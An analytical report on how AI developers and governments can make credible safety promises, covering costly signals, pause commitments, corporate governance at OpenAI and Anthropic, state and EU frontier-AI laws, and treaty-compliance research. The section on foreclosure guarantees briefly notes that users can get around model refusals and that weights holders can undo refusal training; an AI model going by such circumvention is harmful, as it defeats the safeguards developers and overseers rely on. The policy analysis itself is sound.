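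### Do observers respond to the cost?

The separating condition assumes that observers work out what a signal would cost each type of sender. Quek tested how people respond to costs in four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. The description used one of the four mechanisms and gave the cost of the threat as 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

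| Average credibility rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four mechanisms, only reducible costs made a low-cost signal more credible than a free one. Low-cost signals may fail because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a larger one. High costs clearly raised credibility for sunk and reducible costs, and raised it more modestly for tying hands. For instalment costs, the difference between the free and high-cost signals could have been due to chance. If people judge AI companies in the same way, a token payment for outside testing would earn a company no more trust than a press release.

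Participants responded to more than the cost, though. The four groups that read about a free threat rated essentially the same event, yet their averages ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread is almost three times the gain from expensive tied hands, so the phrasing may have mattered more than some of the costs did. The ratings also measure only what observers believe, not whether senders of costlier signals are more likely to follow through.

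An earlier study, Quek (2016), compared senders with receivers directly in a game with real incentives. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk costs. Free threats deterred 51% of the people who received them in the online version and 56% in the laboratory. In yielding to these threats, receivers resembled the readers in the previous section who put too much trust in promises.

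Real observers also have to work out who is sending a signal and whether anyone meant to send it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see costs differently from governments. A company that withholds a model for commercial reasons may appear to be showing restraint. Governments may also treat a company's actions as those of its home state. Xiao (2025) reports that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

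Automation could make intentions even harder to read. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of an accident, such as the downing of an aircraft, when an AI system was responsible. They may want to punish the rival for delegating a lethal decision to a machine. The decision to delegate then becomes a signal, even if the government only wanted a faster air defence.

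### Who punishes a broken promise?

Tying hands works through audience costs, the political or reputational losses a party suffers when it publicly breaks its word. Michael Tomz and others have used survey experiments to measure these costs in public opinion. But in a 2012 historical study, Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found "little evidence" that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. Quek counts this study and one by Snyder and Borghard (2011) among the mixed evidence on whether costly signals work.

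Surveys and historical studies of crises have opposite weaknesses. A survey can present respondents with a clear promise and a clear breach, which real disputes seldom provide. Historians cannot easily count the threats that leaders never made because they feared having to back down, so audience costs could matter a good deal in those cases and leave almost no trace in the record.

Both literatures deal mainly with threats. An AI safety pledge is usually an assurance, and assurances may be less credible. Yoder argues that hawkish voters will not punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary, and he cites experiments in which assurances produced weaker audience costs than threats, or none. Takei (2025), however, concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. The disagreement is unresolved, but no study on either side supports assuming that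 audiences punish a broken assurance as heavily as an empty threat.

Allies, rather than voters, could punish a broken assurance. According to Yoder, the allies would have to matter to the sender, disapprove of the breach and be able to threaten believably to leave. The same conditions are a reasonable way to judge whether an AI company's audiences could punish a broken promise. A customer who learns that a developer skipped a promised test may disapprove but stay if no competitor offers a comparable product. An investor can leave easily but may welcome a faster release. Skilled employees may meet all three conditions if they know about the breach and care about the promise.

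### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A state that makes a threat wants others to think its interests conflict sharply with theirs, while a state that offers reassurance wants them to think the opposite. Yoder argues that this reversal makes honest reassurance harder to recognise, partly because reassurance costs honest senders more.

A state that sincerely threatens war can prepare for it, and the preparations are useful if war comes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo Bay. The evacuation was disruptive, but it reduced the losses he would face in a war, so Quek treats it as a reducible cost. Reassuring signals seldom benefit the sender in this way. A peaceful state that unilaterally cuts its army gives up protection against third parties, and perhaps against the state it is trying to reassure. It may lose more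 from the cut than it gains from being believed. In that case it will keep its army, and its inaction will look the same as a hostile state's.

AI developers face both situations. A testing facility is useful to a developer that intends to test, so a promise to test has a natural reducible-cost signal. Slowing down offers no similar return, because a careful developer that delays a model loses ground to its competitors just as a careless one would. The two may differ only in how much they mind the loss. Observers should therefore expect fewer sincere developers to signal restraint than diligence, and should treat a missing signal of restraint as weaker evidence against a developer.

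Yoder's second reason is that a rising power has reason to feign goodwill. While it is weak, stronger states can punish it for aggression, so it cooperates whatever its aims. Cooperation also helps it grow until they can no longer punish it. By the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing international order. Some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have behaved this way, since cooperation let it avoid containment and keep its economy growing. Its good conduct therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one and was weak evidence of its intentions.

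Early goodwill from an AI company has the same problem when the company is small and depends on regulators, customers and larger partners. Its conduct then is weak evidence of what it would do with the most capable model in the world and few constraints. Restraint by the leading developer is better evidence, because the leader is freer to act otherwise.

Threats do not have this problem. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger, so its growth makes its threat more credible.

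The third difficulty is that observers often cannot tell which of a sender's interests motivated an act. Andrew Kydd describes reassurance as a sequence in which two states might sign a trade treaty, learn to trust each other, and then sign a security treaty. Yoder objects that a state can share another's aims in trade but oppose its aims in security. If the United States and China used their AI dialogue to exchange information about accidents, each would learn that the other wants fewer accidents, but not much about whether the other would accept a limit on training.

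Ambiguity can also make a friendly state look hostile, so a lack of early goodwill can mislead as badly as a show of it. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept high tariffs and quarrelled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere. British officials struggled to tell whether it opposed the liberal economic order or was simply free-riding on Britain's support for it. The local disputes mattered much more to the Americans than to the British, and once rising American power had settled them, the two countries' broader goals turned out to be largely compatible.

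Yoder describes a way to make reassurance more credible, in which the worried state imposes some limited containment whatever the other side does. A hostile state then has less to gain by feigning goodwill. A government could apply this to AI by passing a modest testing law regardless of what companies promise. Companies could no longer avoid the law by making gestures, so any gestures they still made would be more informative.

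### Could the United States demonstrate restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory to an extreme case, in which the United States builds AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country does. Its rivals might fear a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to impose its will on them indefinitely, and might start a war to prevent it. To demonstrate restraint, the United States would have to convince them that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may never be technically possible, but rivals who believed in it could still attack.

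Two problems affect every signal in this setting. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer and stronger. Second, intentions can change because officials are replaced or come to want more as more becomes attainable, so a rival may learn little about a country's intentions in 2032 from a sincere promise made in 2026.

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint. An aggressive United States would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it could then try to dominate its rivals. It would therefore accept any such cost that the restrained type would accept, as the careless developer did when trust was worth 20 to it. Tying hands works somewhat better in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise must be larger than the gains from domination. American voters might not punish a broken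 promise that benefited them, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. But it could wait until the assets were returned and then attack. To address this, it could keep a large stock of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. It could benefit from the chips indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But the stock would have to be large enough to deter an aggressive government and small enough for a restrained one to accept, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back. Because powerful AI could make most assets abundant, Patell and Guest also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts.

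A stronger approach would remove the option altogether. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or that refuse to use them against other countries. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees and doubt that current methods could deliver them. Users can often get around a model's refusals, and anyone with access to its weights can easily undo the training that produced them. Rivals would also have to believe that no secret system existed. Even a harmless system might help invent a weapon that worked without it or build a successor with no such limits.

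For the near term, Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger say before a first strike, which would make it harder for a president to act alone. Such a law would need careful drafting. One earlier bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week, and an automated strike might meet neither condition. Some measures could also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might reassure a rival about how the United States would use them, but might also convince it that such weapons were close.

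The paper is a theoretical argument, and no government has tried most of these measures. Its more hopeful claim is that a modest signal might be enough, because rivals will be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would use one against them. Suppose a rival would attack if it put the danger (the chance that all three are true) above 4%. If it were certain of the first two and gave the third a 50% chance, a signal about the third would need a likelihood ratio of 24 to bring the danger down to 4%. If it instead gave the first a 20% chance and the other two 50% each, the danger would start at 5%, and a ratio of 1.5 would be enough.

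Uncertainty reduces how much the rival's opinion has to change, but a signal still will not change that opinion if an aggressive United States would send it just as readily.

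## Why do sincere promises lapse, and what can bind their makers?

A costly signal can persuade an observer that a developer means to keep a promise, but the developer may still break it, because the choice it faces later may differ from the one it expected. Economists call this time inconsistency, where a plan that is best for a party when announced is no longer best when it must be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives a well-known example. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain announces that it will not protect houses there. Even if the government means what it says, people build anyway, because they expect that it will prefer to protect the houses once they are standing.

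Suppose a developer promises to pause training if a model reaches a danger threshold. If it broke the promise, it would lose customers, staff and trust, which is how tied hands work. Say this loss amounts to 5 units of harm to the developer. Pausing would do 2 units of harm while its lead is large, but 10 once a rival is close enough to overtake it during the pause. The developer makes the promise while it is far ahead and fully intends to keep it, since pausing would then do less harm than breaking its word. If a rival has caught up by the time the model reaches the threshold, the developer keeps training because pausing would now do more harm.

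If there is a 30% chance that a rival will be close by then, this sincere promise has a 70% chance of being kept. More evidence of sincerity cannot raise that figure, so an observer would have to study the rival to improve the forecast.

### Other reasons promises lapse

The rival's progress is a shift in relative power, which political scientists have used to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are better. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) emphasised large, rapid shifts, in which the rising state may be unable to offer enough today to make up for what the declining state expects to lose. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions along the way.

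The same problem can prevent an AI agreement from starting. A developer that is behind might promise to join a pause later if the leader pauses now and lets it catch up. Once it has caught up, it may have little reason to keep its promise. A leader that foresees this will not pause.

New leaders or owners can change how much a company loses by breaking its promise. Part of the loss of 5 in the example may be the embarrassment of the executives who made the promise. If a new owner puts that loss at only 1, it will break the promise even with a large lead, when it would lose 2 by pausing.

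A developer may also lack the capacity to comply. *On Compliance* (Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, 1993) argued that states often violate treaties because the text is ambiguous or they lack the means to comply, rather than because they judged that violation would serve their interests. A developer whose tests miss a dangerous capability won't know that its promise to pause applies. A larger penalty would help only if it led the developer to build better tests.

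Finally, new information can make it reasonable to revise a promise. A developer might learn that its threshold measures textbook knowledge of biology, when the real danger is practical help in a laboratory. The developer could then lose 10 by pausing at that threshold, without making anyone safer. But a developer that only wants to keep up with a rival can give the same explanation. An observer can ask whether the evidence would have justified the revision without a close rival, and whether the developer said in advance what would make it change the threshold.

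### Removing the option or raising its price

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking a promise harder or more expensive. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. A developer could similarly give an independent body one of two digital keys needed to run its largest computers. If the body withheld its key when the developer reached the agreed threshold for pausing, the developer would have to pause regardless of how much it would lose.

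The device raises the developer's expected loss from making the promise from 2.9 (a 70% chance of losing 2 and a 30% chance of losing 5) to 4.4. The increase comes from the 30% case, where the developer can no longer avoid the loss of 10. The developer also needs the key holder's consent to make even a reasonable revision. The device may not bind the developer completely, since it could rent computers elsewhere.

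A bond leaves the developer free to break its promise but makes it lose more by doing so. The developer deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it if it fails to pause. The chips that Patell and Guest suggest placing in another country would serve as such a deposit. In the example, the bond must be worth more than 5, so that the developer loses more than 10 in total by breaking the promise. If the third party could prove only half of all breaches, the bond would have to be worth more than 10. Someone also has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and even a large bond is a much weaker deterrent if the developer can choose a lenient judge.

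The developer could also promise to pause only if its closest rivals do. If they pause, it keeps its relative position and might lose about 2 by pausing. If they carry on, the promise doesn't require it to pause. The developer is likely to comply either way, but it pauses only in the first case. If every developer waits for another to stop first, all of them comply and none of them pauses. A government that needs a pause should therefore forecast what the whole group will do.

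In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would have to keep this promise when a rival was close, which is when it would give up the most by stopping. It would also have to judge whether the rival was sufficiently safety-conscious, and it would have a strong incentive to decide that the rival was not.

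### Giving someone else the decision

Corporate control structures change who weighs the cost of pausing. Managers with shares in the developer may put that cost at 10, while a trustee without shares might put it at 3 and insist on the pause. For this to work, the trustee must know that the model has reached the threshold, have the legal power to stop the managers, and be able to use that power without destroying the company.

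Events at OpenAI tested the last condition in 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many saying they might join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

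The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but did not accuse him of breaking a safety promise, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board ordered a pause. But it showed that staff and investors can make it very hard for a board to use its legal power. If a threatened walkout meant that the trustee would lose 7 instead of 3 by insisting on a pause, she too would prefer to break the promise and lose 5.

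In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 gave the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A committee of the nonprofit kept the authority to halt a model's release on safety grounds. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns, and almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

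Nonprofit control survived at least partly because officials outside OpenAI had legal standing to object. An observer assessing a control structure should therefore ask who can change it, as well as what powers it confers. The shared directors are a weakness, since most of the people who supervise the company for the foundation also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and under the trust's design they can elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In the example, shareholders facing a cost of 10 could remove the trustee's power instead of trying to persuade her.

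The trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its promise to pause so that it depended on competitors. A promise can therefore lapse while trustees are in place. This does not show that the trust failed, since the trustees may have agreed with the change. There is no well-known case of the trustees overruling Anthropic's managers on safety, so their power is largely untested.

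### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

A legislature can discourage companies from breaking published promises by making those promises enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois adopted the same thresholds. The three states' laws largely agree, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

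The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories with the most capable models commit to write a safety and security framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

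| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
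| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | None required | State centre helps review frameworks | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |

California's law covers the breach in the worked example. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty, although only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations, which makes a hidden breach more likely to come out.

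But the developer can still change its framework. Under the California Legislature's text, it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. A developer that sees a rival catching up could therefore delete its promise to pause before its model reaches the threshold.

The penalty is also small compared with what is at stake. If one unit in the example is $100 million, pausing with a rival close costs $1 billion and breaking the promise costs $500 million. A $1 million penalty raises the cost of breaking it to $501 million. Even for a company with only $500 million in annual revenue, the penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers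 reduced the penalty and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law gives New York more ways to supervise developers than California has. Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and renew their registration statements at least every two years, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. A state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help the office review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

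It is less clear how New York would treat a developer that published a good framework and then ignored it. The New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* lists missing reports and false statements as grounds for a lawsuit, but does not mention breaches of a company's own framework. A developer that broke its framework and claimed to have followed it would at least risk a lawsuit over that claim.

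Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires independent safety audits of frontier developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first law to mandate such audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may read unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

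An audit could matter more than the penalty, because the cost of 5 in the example assumes that people learn of the breach. If they learn of only half of all breaches, the expected cost falls to 2.5. An audit that raised the chance of discovery to 90% would raise the expected cost by 2, to 4.5, while the largest Illinois penalty would add 0.03. The developer would still break its promise if pausing cost 10, but it would now keep it if pausing cost 3 or 4.

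People disagree about whether anyone can perform such audits well. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quoted TechNet, an industry group, which objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

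The EU's penalties are large enough, at least on paper, to change the decision in the example. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 6 units. Adding that to the existing 5 raises the cost of the breach to 11, more than the 10 for pausing. But the fine would change the decision only if the company saw at least a five-in-six chance of paying the full amount. The fine is also only indirectly linked to the company's own promise, because the Commission fines companies for violating the Act, not the code. A signatory that ignores its framework mainly loses its easiest way of showing that it obeys the Act.

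### Enforcement to December 2026

By early December 2026, there was very little evidence of how well these laws bind developers. The RAISE Act and SB 315 had not yet taken effect, and the Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty for breaking a framework. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

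In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. To settle the dispute, a court would have to interpret wording that OpenAI wrote, and ambiguous wording can make even a legally binding promise hard to enforce.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, before the state's law took effect. An enforcement unit makes a lawsuit more likely, but its value as a signal depends on whether it has the staff and budget to bring one.

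Like promises, state laws can lapse. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that discouraged states from regulating AI. A developer that expects Congress to override the state laws has less reason to fear a penalty several years from now.

### Would binding rules make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law sets no particular standards for what they disclose. A company that writes "we will pause" and then carries on could therefore face a lawsuit, a risk it could largely avoid by writing "we will consider appropriate measures" instead.

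Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which fits this objection. But a $1 million penalty seems too small to explain the change. According to CBS News, OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, despite its audits and larger penalties. Their support is only modest evidence against the objection, because they would still write their own frameworks.

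Lawmakers can limit the problem by setting minimum standards, so that a company cannot escape its duties through vague drafting. California may move in this direction. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, which included safety and security standards.

Another reply is that a binding promise is worth more to the developer that makes it, because the audience trusts it more. In the worked example, the promise costs the developer 2.9 on average without a binding device and 4.4 with one. Suppose the audience gives a non-binding promise only 70% of the trust it gives a binding one. The developer will then make a non-binding promise if full trust is worth more than about 4.1 to it, and a binding one if full trust is worth more than 4.4. Binding deters only the few developers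 for whom full trust is worth between 4.1 and 4.4. If the audience naively gives every promise full trust, developers will make non-binding promises whenever that trust is worth more than 2.9, and binding deters many more of them.

The public loses something when a developer stays silent, because a promise with a 70% chance of being kept is better than none. Suppose 100 developers would make the non-binding promise and all of them reach the threshold, where about 70 would pause. If the promise were fully binding, every developer that made it would pause, so binding would produce more pauses as long as it deterred fewer than 30 developers from promising.

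## Does signing change conduct, or do the willing sign?

The comparison of binding and non-binding promises counted every pause as an effect of the promise, although some developers would have paused without promising anything. Comparing parties that signed with parties that did not is also a misleading measure of a promise's effect if parties already willing to comply are more likely to sign, which is called a selection effect.

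Suppose an agreement is open to 100 parties. Sixty would do what it requires even if it did not exist, and 40 would not. Fifty of the willing and ten of the unwilling sign, and signing changes nobody's conduct.

| | Willing | Unwilling | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Do not sign | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Suppose 60% of parties would comply with an agreement whether or not they signed it, and the rest would not comply either way. If five-sixths of the willing parties sign and a quarter of the unwilling ones do, 83% of signatories will comply, compared with 25% of non-signatories. The agreement has no effect on conduct, despite this gap of 58 percentage points. A signature is still good evidence about any one party, because willing parties are about 3.3 times as likely to sign as unwilling ones. Learning that a party has signed raises the estimated probability that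 it will comply from 60% to 83%.

This evidence depends on who chooses to sign. If a government pressed all 100 parties into signing, only 60% of them would comply, and an observer could learn nothing from a signature about whether a party would comply.

Whether signing changes conduct also matters for forecasting compliance when conditions get worse. Suppose that 50 of 60 signatories would comply even without signing. Compliance is 83% if signing has no effect and 92% if it makes half of the unwilling signatories comply. Now suppose a rival catches up and 20 of the 50 willing signatories become unwilling. Compliance falls to 50% if signing has no effect, but only to 75% if it still makes half of the unwilling comply. Because the two rates are close in easy years, a forecaster can learn little from a good record in those years about which rate to expect in a hard one.

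### Easy promises and good records

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes traced many treaty violations to unclear texts and a lack of means to comply. They belong to what some political scientists call the managerial school, whose members observed that states generally comply with treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They concluded that treaty-makers should rely on technical help, better dispute settlement and more openness. Openness would also deter deliberate violators by making discovery more likely.

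Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought that states had mostly promised things that were easy to do. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts. She finds few in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, although her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

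Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two states each charge tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating by suspending the treaty for a time. As the agreed tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. In their example, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

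If this is right, treaties with weak enforcement should be shallow, and as treaties deepen, their enforcement should get stronger. Downs and colleagues found examples of both. Several Cold War arms treaties left the two sides' existing plans largely intact. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of the early cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also strengthened enforcement. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation against a violator unless its members unanimously object, whereas under the earlier system either party to a dispute could block it.

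Interpreting each of these historical cases requires guessing what states would have done without the treaty. The Montreal Protocol is a debatable example because it restricted trade with countries outside it and its parties later agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. States that trust each other might also accept both deeper cuts and stronger penalties, so the cuts need not depend on the penalties.

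Because some promises are easy to keep, an observer still can't use every compliance record as a base rate. If a developer has published every safety report on time, it has kept a promise that required a few weeks of staff work, which is weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise to stop training for six months.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate selection from effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a member promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions. For instance, if an importer owes a foreign supplier, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Members choose whether and when to accept this duty, but cannot later withdraw. Half had still not accepted it after about three decades of membership.

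Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept the IMF's Article VIII to convince investors that they will keep their markets open. The commitment discourages later restrictions because imposing them would damage the government's reputation. Using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than others to restrict payments.

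By 1997, 38 signatories had never broken the rules, while the Dominican Republic had restricted payments in all 31 years of the data. Simmons found that one of the strongest predictors of violations by signatories between 1982 and 1995 was how common restrictions were in the country's region. Raising that regional rate by two standard deviations raised a country's predicted chance of a violation by 62 percentage points. She argues that investors excuse a violation when many similar countries are committing one, and cannot easily punish them all. Governments with a reputation for respecting the law at home, and those with a healthier balance of payments, were less likely to violate the rules.

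von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. The raw counts look remarkably like the invented example. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, so they met the standard 74% of the time. Non-signatories restricted in 1,326 of 1,746, and so met it 24% of the time. Treating each year as a separate observation, the signature has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. (The years are not really independent, because a country that restricts payments one year usually does so the next.)

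The timing suggested to von Stein that countries were willing to comply before they signed. The share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31% in the roughly four years before they signed. After she controlled for economic conditions, their conduct in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Even long before signing, they restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

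The Fund's procedure helps explain this. Its staff first urged members to remove restrictions and usually encouraged them to sign only afterwards. Countries complied best in the year they signed, when the Fund generally did not allow restrictions, and somewhat less well later. Von Stein argues that this decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments removed restrictions to build a lasting reputation.

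Some governments may be more committed to open markets than others, and controlling for wealth or trade does not solve that problem because no dataset records the commitment. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model with three linked equations, which predict whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. The model also estimates whether the unexplained part of the decision to sign is correlated with the unexplained part of later conduct. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured traits that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which could have been due to chance.

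After this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly works as a screen. A government has to spend political effort removing its restrictions before it can join, and one that plans to bring them back will rarely bother. This makes joining a costly signal, in the sense used earlier.

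Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking the promise will have serious consequences, governments that expect to break it stay out, so the treaty screens because it constrains. They added that countries may have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before the signature.

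They also challenged the statistics. One variable in von Stein's equation for signing equalled one only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing perfectly in those cases. A model of this type cannot give reliable estimates with such a variable. When they changed one feature of the analysis at a time, correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. Most of the difference from the original 27 points came from other choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

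For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They took 66 countries that had signed in the fifth year of a six-year period and looked for partners among 1,634 periods without a signing. Partners had to have restricted payments in the same number of the four preceding years and to have had a similar estimated chance of signing. Partners also resembled the signatories on measures that might reflect a commitment to open markets, such as freedom of investment flows and membership of the world trade system. Simmons and Hopkins matched 42 to 47 of the signatories. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners (95% confidence interval 4 to 43 points).

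Matching can only pair countries on measured traits, so a hidden commitment to open markets could still explain part of the 24 points. The matched signatories were also unusual in that about 66% of them still had restrictions in the year before signing, while signatories as a whole had mostly removed theirs by then. Since the Fund generally expected countries to remove restrictions before signing, some of the 24 points may come from that entry requirement rather than the legal promise.

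In all three papers, signatories restricted payments much less often than non-signatories. The raw gap is about 50 points, and even the estimates most favourable to the treaty put the effect of signing at only around half of that. A forecaster could have used signatures to predict which countries would restrict payments without settling whether signing changed their conduct. But signing probably would not have transformed an unwilling government's behaviour.

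### Human rights treaties

Signatures have been less informative in other fields, such as human rights. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than those that had not. After Hathaway controlled for other influences, such as democracy and war, ratification was seldom associated with better practices, and in some analyses it was associated with worse ones.

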